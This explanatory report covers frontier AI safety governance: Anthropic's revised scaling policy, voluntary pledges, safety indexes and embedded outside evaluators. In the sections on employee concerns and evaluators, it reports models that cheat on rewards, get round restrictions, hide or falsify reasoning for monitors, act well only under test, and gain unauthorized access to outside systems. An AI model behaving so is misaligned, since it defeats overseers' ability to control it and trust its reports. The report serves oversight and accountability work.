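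The previous section's race table describes a situation between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. This is the most worrying case, and the policy contains no promise to delay in it. The evidence is also hard to get, because Anthropic would have to know what its rivals are training and how well they protect it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either of the two situations applies.

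The company's reason, as in its June warning about slowing down alone, is that the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that a careful company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The claim about transparency has some merit, since the risk reports and the roadmap gave outsiders more to examine than before.

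Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *TIME* in February that the change suggested a shift to triage, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold without the matching safeguards was a visible breach. Under the new one, successive reports could each show slightly more risk than the last, with a reasonable explanation every time.

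Some readers also asked whether Anthropic had given up pausing altogether. In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. But rivals, employees and the public can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise to pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as confirming to investors that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic could probably manage the safety problem if it mostly takes good operations and people who care, but that if the problem requires far more than that, "things look rather grim for everyone."

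Other developers loosened comparable promises earlier. OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, allowed release only if a model's risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and further development only if it was high or lower. The 2025 version relies instead on a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The 2025 version also no longer includes persuasion as a tracked risk category.

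In May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or add further protections. By February 2025, the company wrote that a response plan *may* involve a hold. In September 2025, it extended its framework with a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model that it rated high risk, and would stop developing one that it rated critical. But Meta counted only dangers that the model would *uniquely* enable, so a capability that rivals already offered might not count. Meta replaced this framework with an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in 2026, around the launch of its Muse Spark model.

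Most of these frameworks thus compare a company's model with its rivals' models. The weakness is that if four companies each argue that their model adds little to the danger from the other three, all four can release their models and nobody is responsible for the total danger. Anthropic's policy at least makes this argument harder to use, because it requires more people to agree.

### Who inside the company can say no

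Anthropic calls the comparison with rivals "marginal risk analysis." When this analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to represent its public mission, to approve the risk report too. For an ordinary risk report, the board and the Trust only hear about the decision afterward.

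| Body | What it can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training or release of a model | One runs the company and the other is on its staff |
| Anthropic's board | Changes to the policy; risk reports that lean on marginal risk | Receives other risk reports after approval |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk reports that lean on marginal risk; the choice of outside reviewers | Only consulted on changes to the policy |
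| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing by itself | Leadership can reject its advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Release of a model | Has to learn of the problem in time |
| Google DeepMind's internal councils | A response plan they find inadequate | Part of the company whose models they review |

The Trust gained some of its powers only in April 2026, when Anthropic let it demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Its greater power was supposed to be choosing directors. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would take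 control only once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee may be excellent at choosing directors but unable to judge whether a claim about covert capabilities is true.

OpenAI's strongest internal check is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release. State officials have an interest in whether this veto works. However, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the business then.

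Each of these bodies depends on what the staff tell it. A board that meets a few times a year can't read training logs, and the people who built the model choose which evidence goes into the risk reports the board sees.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a remedy that banks and listed companies already use. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so that the managers whose work they examine can't filter the findings. A Chief Audit Executive would propose a plan of what to examine and the board would approve it. The auditors could look at three layers:

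- **The model:** whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what it can really do, and whether its safeguards block attacks.
- **The systems around it:** whether the company protects its weights, controls access and notices incidents.
- **Governance:** whether the people who are supposed to stop a release can do so, and whether anyone can bypass them.

Findings about a model provide the most direct evidence, but producing them requires scarce experts, and they go out of date fastest. Governance changes more slowly and costs less to examine. Gomez and colleagues therefore favor auditing different layers on different schedules. They cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, so annual audits would miss about two out of three releases before launch.

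They see advantages in a mixed team, where the audit chief sits inside the company and outside specialists do some of the work. Such a team can give secrets to its most trusted members and give others only the information they need. Secure rooms and time-limited access could lower the risk of leaks. A fully outsourced team would look more independent, but would spread sensitive information further.

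Anthropic already reviews its own implementation of its safety policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures. That outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A company could publish every risk report on time, get every signature and still have misjudged the risk. An internal auditor could also check whether the controls work, including for models the company never releases. Gomez and colleagues regard such models as largely outside current external checks.

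An internal audit cannot stop a release by itself. It gives the board better information, which the board then has to act on. The findings would normally stay inside the company, so an audit is more useful to a board that wants to know about problems than to members of the public who doubt that the board wants to know.

### Employees who doubt the strongest models can be released

Employees often know about a problem before any board does. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult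 or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests.

The sources gave two main reasons. First, a more capable model gets better at cheating to earn its rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around its restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for their human monitors.

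Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared the executives would put profit first.

Anonymous accounts like these can't show how widespread the doubts are, since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the central claim in its response. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests.

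Anthropic is right that risk begins before release, and its policy covers some internal use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analyzed publicly.

Anthropic's employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board receives quarterly updates. The policy bars agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting channel is for breaches, so it does not cover an employee's objection that the policy itself is too weak.

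Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. News reports differed on what Anthropic was pausing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general releases. That would affect customers, whereas a delay in pretraining affects a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic could keep using its existing models in either case.

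*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) put the delay at six weeks or more, which Anthropic would use for work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to these areas and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Transfers on that scale are a large commitment and hard to fake. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to mind a short delay, though they might mind a long one.

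Earlier in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Amodei now wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, and could extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

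## Voluntary pledges to governments and how well companies keep them

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its leaders and board agree. A promise to a government ought to be harder to drop, because it is public and the government could pursue a law instead. Frontier developers have made three such promises, none with a penalty for breaking it: to the Biden White House in 2023, at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and to the Trump White House on September 29, 2026.

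Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, see some advantages in promises that carry no penalties. Companies can try different ways of meeting them and can pursue goals other than avoiding litigation. The same promise can also work in countries with very different laws. But a company may sign and do nothing, or do only the easy part, and still appear to the public to have taken serious action.

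### The eight promises of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight pledges. Companies would have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), and would work toward sharing what they learned with each other and governments. They would guard unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, publish each major model's abilities and limits, study the harm AI could do to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

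Some of these commitments are specific enough to check, such as having a program for detecting insider threats. Others could mean almost anything. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams."

The pledge also covered fewer models than a casual reader would think. In the July version, the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the September version, they applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either wording, a company could release a slightly weaker and much cheaper model to hundreds of millions of people without having promised to red-team it.

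The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept the commitments, so Wang and colleagues tried to check using public evidence. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase quoted from the text, and scored all 16 companies on each one, for a total of 480 scores. A company got 1 if it had published enough to show that it met that part of the commitment, and 0 if it had not.

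Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledge. If two people who have studied the pledge closely disagree on about a quarter of the items, a company has a lot of room to decide for itself whether it has kept its promises.

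The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fit the first group's business better. This makes it hard to credit the pledge for what the companies did. For instance, all 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they probably would have done so anyway because it helps sell the models.

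Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual company scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and no company met all three. Only Anthropic indicated having a program for detecting insider threats.

A company that scored zero here may still have weights that are hard to steal. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures in public, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything about their models. Some signatories also mostly use models built by others, so they have few weights of their own to protect. Still, for each of the three indicators, public evidence showed that at least one company met it, so the others could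 probably have disclosed more without helping anyone steal their weights.

The zeros for rewarding outsiders who report flaws are harder to excuse. Eight companies showed no sign of offering such rewards for their AI systems, and the average score was 34%. A reward program works only if the people who might find flaws know about it, so if a determined search turns up nothing, the program is either missing or not much use.

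The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. At the low end, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal AI testing body, examine their models directly.

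Public evidence can make compliance look better or worse than it is. A company gets no credit for promises it keeps quietly, but it gets credit for publishing the right document even if its other conduct conflicts with the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, so true compliance could be lower than 53% as well as higher.

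On the pledge's first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had asked the seven original signatories directly about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed a similar pattern, with progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. The two methods' agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both relied on what companies chose to disclose.

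Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as success, fit the kind of company that signs them, and include a way for the public to check whether they are kept. For example, companies could publish a report after six months on what they had done for each promise and which of those things they would not have done without it.

### Seoul and the promise not to build

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they agreed to identify the risks of their frontier models and to set and justify limits on acceptable risk. They also agreed to plan how to stay within those limits and not to develop any model that could not meet them.

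This went further than the 2023 pledge, which did not commit any company to stopping. It also gave government endorsement to the safety frameworks that the leading companies had begun to write. But each company sets its own limits, so a developer whose new model would exceed one can either hold the model back or decide that the limit was wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines. Its reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost." All four companies had signed the Seoul pledge. It is arguable whether they have broken it, because each can answer that its current safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and no government or court is responsible for settling the question.

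Other cases are clearer. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, also signed the Seoul commitments. Two years later, Z.ai had not published a safety framework, and the index's first recommendation for Mistral was to publish a full one. The commitments include no official consequences for breaking them, and neither company faced any under them.

An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that governments should turn the promises made at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits into requirements to test models before deployment and share the results. It also called for clearer capability thresholds that would trigger further audits. It compared these requirements to seatbelts, which became mandatory only after thousands of people had died. How to write a good requirement remains an open question, but without one, the companies that most needed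 a framework could sign the Seoul pledge and not write one.

### How seven reviewers graded nine companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its Summer 2026 index, the fourth edition, assesses nine companies on indicators in six areas. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Seoul commitments. The institute collected evidence until June 3 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey it sent to the companies.

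Seven experts in AI research and governance then gave each company a grade for each area. They judged against absolute standards, not by comparing companies with each other, and each reviewer decided how much weight the indicators deserved. The institute averaged their grades into these results:

| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
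| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. The gap of more than a full point between Google DeepMind and the companies below Meta is much more informative.

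"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of its own systems, and its support for safety research. No company got above a D+, and six of the nine failed. The index credits some constructive attempts, such as OpenAI's call for governance institutions and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but the reviewers judged them "entirely inadequate." They also questioned the field's reliance on reading models' internal workings and written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention."

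OpenAI's C in the index and its 83% in the study of the 2023 pledge measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published some evidence for each part of a loosely worded promise. The index's reviewers judged whether the company's practices were good enough, and a company can keep most of a weak promise without coming close to that standard. The studies agree on the order of the leading companies, with OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places, then Google, and Meta behind.

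The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, takes positions on AI policy. Its *Vision into Action* called for strict liability for the most advanced AI systems, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Some of the index's indicators, such as those on policy engagement and on endorsing an October 2025 statement about superintelligence, reward companies for agreeing with views of this kind. Two of the seven reviewers founded advocacy groups. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would lose marks partly for its opinions, but readers can see that a company lacks a safety framework without sharing the institute's politics.

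Companies also earn credit on another indicator for answering the institute's survey. Five did so (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also gives the reviewers more to praise, and the published averages don't show which explanation matters more. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers also can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement among the seven reviewers or an average of very different grades.

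The index uses more outside evidence than Wang and colleagues did. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages people from speaking up. Such contradictions come to light only if someone outside the company hears about them. Neither reviewers nor survey answers can establish whether a company runs the tests it describes on its most powerful internal model, or what its leaders do when the results are bad. Somebody has to examine non-public records to find out.

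The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the narrower purpose of assessing, each year, how much developers disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its distribution and use. Wang and colleagues took their scoring method from the 2023 edition. Because the index measures openness and not safety, a developer could score well by describing poor safeguards in detail. The index is most useful for showing what information outsiders would have to ask developers for.

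### Four layers of control in the White House Accord

President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the newest pledge after a White House meeting on September 29, 2026. It is called both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI, and an order Trump signed the same day requires federal agencies to use it. The accord followed several incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

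The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had been among the first to sign in 2023, are not on the list. The text fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to put in place:

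| Layer | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack into systems |
| Internal team | The company's staff | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | An independent outside organization | Assess separately whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
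| Board committee | An independent committee of the company's directors | Receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company fixes the problems |

The accord improves on the 2023 red-teaming promise in one respect, because its first layer applies during training, when outsiders know least, whereas the earlier promise applied to major public releases. The structure also makes sense, because an internal team can catch ordinary mistakes much faster than an auditor who visits once a year.

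How much the accord changes depends on the company. Anthropic already commissioned an outside review of its procedures about once a year, and OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee. Meta had more to do, since the Future of Life Institute was still urging it in July to set up audits of its safety framework. The institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI creates one because of the accord, that would be a real gain, even if it changes nothing at the companies that were already ahead.

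The accord's weaknesses concern who checks the company, what they can see, what standard they apply, and what they can compel or publish. Three of the four layers consist of the company's own staff and directors. For the fourth, the accord has the company "partner with" an outsider, but doesn't prevent it from choosing and paying a friendly one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes that arrangement.

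The published terms set no minimum level of access. An auditor who reads internal logs and interviews engineers would satisfy the third layer. An evaluator who tests the finished controls from outside, without seeing how the company uses its models internally, would apparently satisfy it too.

The most serious problem is the standard for the audits. Auditors must assess whether controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring system to examine one in every hundred tasks that its AI agents carry out. If the system does so reliably, an auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended, without judging whether one in a hundred is enough. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so a common standard may come later, but they would write it themselves.

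The board committee has the most authority because it must make sure problems are fixed, but it doesn't have to publish what it learns or tell the government. The accord names no body to enforce it, sets no penalty, and doesn't require a company to delay a release after a bad audit. Its stated purpose is to give companies, their customers and the public confidence, yet the public may never see an auditor's report. Researchers who wanted to repeat the study of the 2023 pledge for this accord would have less evidence, because the earlier pledge included a promise of public reporting.

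### The case for the accord and the objections

The signatories mostly defended the accord as a beginning. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did. Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation, and described the developers as "moving together as one." Dario Amodei, who wants legislation, also called the accord a start. The text includes a line accepting that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

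Trump offered a different defense, arguing that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them, and that the companies had already shown "tremendous self-policing." This is the argument from expertise again, and it supports the first two layers better than the rest. Trump also signed the third layer, which would be pointless if outsiders really couldn't understand the models.

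There is also a practical case for accepting a weak pledge. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Congress had reached no agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the ideas in an earlier House report obsolete. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the same event, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The realistic alternative to a weak federal pledge in September was therefore no federal pledge. A company that has built an audit team and a board committee would also find a later law easier to follow.

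But the supporters disagreed about what came next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasted Amodei, who called the accord a "start," with David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, who treated the job as done and said the companies were "accepting responsibility." If the White House takes Sacks's view, the pledge could make legislation less likely by giving politicians a reason to say the problem is under control.

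The libertarian Cato Institute gave the accord qualified support. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In August, Londoño had criticized a voluntary government scheme for testing models in the Cato Institute's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone*, saying it raised more questions than it answered. The accord avoids one of that scheme's faults because it is public.

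Critics objected to the lack of a penalty for breaking the pledges. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, which burdens the public. The deterrence formula given earlier supports the same conclusion. With no fine, the expected penalty is whatever customers, employees and politicians do after they hear of a broken promise, and they may not hear of it if companies have no duty to publish.

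Amodei's September essay compared outside evaluators inside Anthropic to bank examiners. Before the accord existed, the writer David Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners matter only because the government backs them with serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf's objection about penalties applies even more to the accord's auditors, who have no government backing.

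Pledges without penalties can still have some effect, because companies would not bother to sign them if reputation did not matter. A broken pledge may also lead an existing authority to act. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses, would be a natural choice to pursue a company that misled its customers about its safety controls, although Trump left it out when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who misuse AI.

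Third Way's *Check Before Launch* grants that most labs are responsible and cooperate with voluntary government testing before release, but argues that voluntary review "is not a durable solution." The same reasoning applies to voluntary pledges, because they work best for companies already inclined to comply, and a dangerous model from one company that ignores a pledge would harm everyone.

### From signatures to deadlines

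The accord set no dates, and its first real test is whether the companies do what they signed up to do. In mid-October, the White House task force on AI, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

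On December 3, more than two months after the signing, task force members met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. The White House now lists Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI, which it listed in September. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer language for the last step, saying companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

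Dates make a pledge easier to check. On January 1, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, which Semafor still called nonbinding.

The deadlines are in an odd order, though, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the minimum standards. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have little to audit against. Companies could use that month to let auditors criticize the draft standards, which would be more valuable than a late check on whether staff followed them, but the schedule doesn't require this. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that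 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

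## Outside evaluators with access inside the companies

The White House accord sets no minimum level of access, so how much each evaluator can see depends on its contract with the company. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies for weeks or longer, though on different terms.

### What evaluators could learn from outside

Until recently, most outside testing happened shortly before release. OpenAI has let independent teams test early checkpoints with their own methods since GPT-4, and METR has run similar tests on Anthropic's models.

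The limits of this approach became clear in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API, the connection that customers' software uses. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not find the limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic shared a little extra evidence that progress was roughly on trend. When an evaluator's tests are too easy to find a model's limits, the evaluator depends more on what the company chooses to share.

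Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons why tests of a finished model miss too much. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on what surrounds the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. And a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

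Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, wants embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with continuing access similar to an employee's. It was preparing to become one, so it had a stake in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports its case, since a check just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### Who holds the power at each step

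The company first chooses its evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators with expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and for independence, which means that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR took no payment for an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Updates* puts its new funding commitments at around $71 million in six months. METR depends on Anthropic for access rather than money, and without that access it would have little to assess.

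In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" and gives other reasons to doubt METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to decline the job. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

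People also move between the two organizations. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move to METR and wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton seems unlikely to go easy on a former employer, and a former member of the safety team knows where to look for problems. Still, an evaluator staffed by former insiders may share the company's assumptions about which risks matter, even if it is financially independent.

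The company also has more bargaining power in contract negotiations, since it can decline to sign. The contract sets the question, the length of the visit and what the evaluator may publish. The evaluator's main bargaining power is its reputation, because a company gains little credibility from a review by someone nobody trusts. Apollo got OpenAI to agree to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency." Without that explanation, readers could mistake a report on a small part of the company for a report on all of it.

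The company decides which accounts and files to open to evaluators. It has good reason to be careful, because an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an obvious target. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Evaluators have the most freedom during testing, when they can choose methods and follow up on surprises. Their presence can also lead a company to recheck its own records. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set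 that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outsiders found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

Next, the company reads a draft. It needs to correct factual errors and identify secrets, but it can also press for softer conclusions. METR (2026) handled this sensibly in May, when it reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, explained the differences, and recommended reading the original.

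The last steps are redaction and publication. The company usually makes the final decision on what is confidential, and some contracts let it block publication of the report. After publication, an evaluator cannot make the company fix a fault or delay a release. It has to rely on the board, customers or a government to act on its findings.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team the employee-like access that Dario Amodei had promised in September. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

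Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights than METR, so METR's terms are not Anthropic's standard ones.

Sam Altman made a similar promise on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce builds tools for understanding how they behave. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

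Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo will examine whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, in which Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations and judge how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating).

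| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Subject | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Attempts by models to subvert alignment or control | Redaction of confidential material; can request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site team, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Redaction of confidential material; can request delays |

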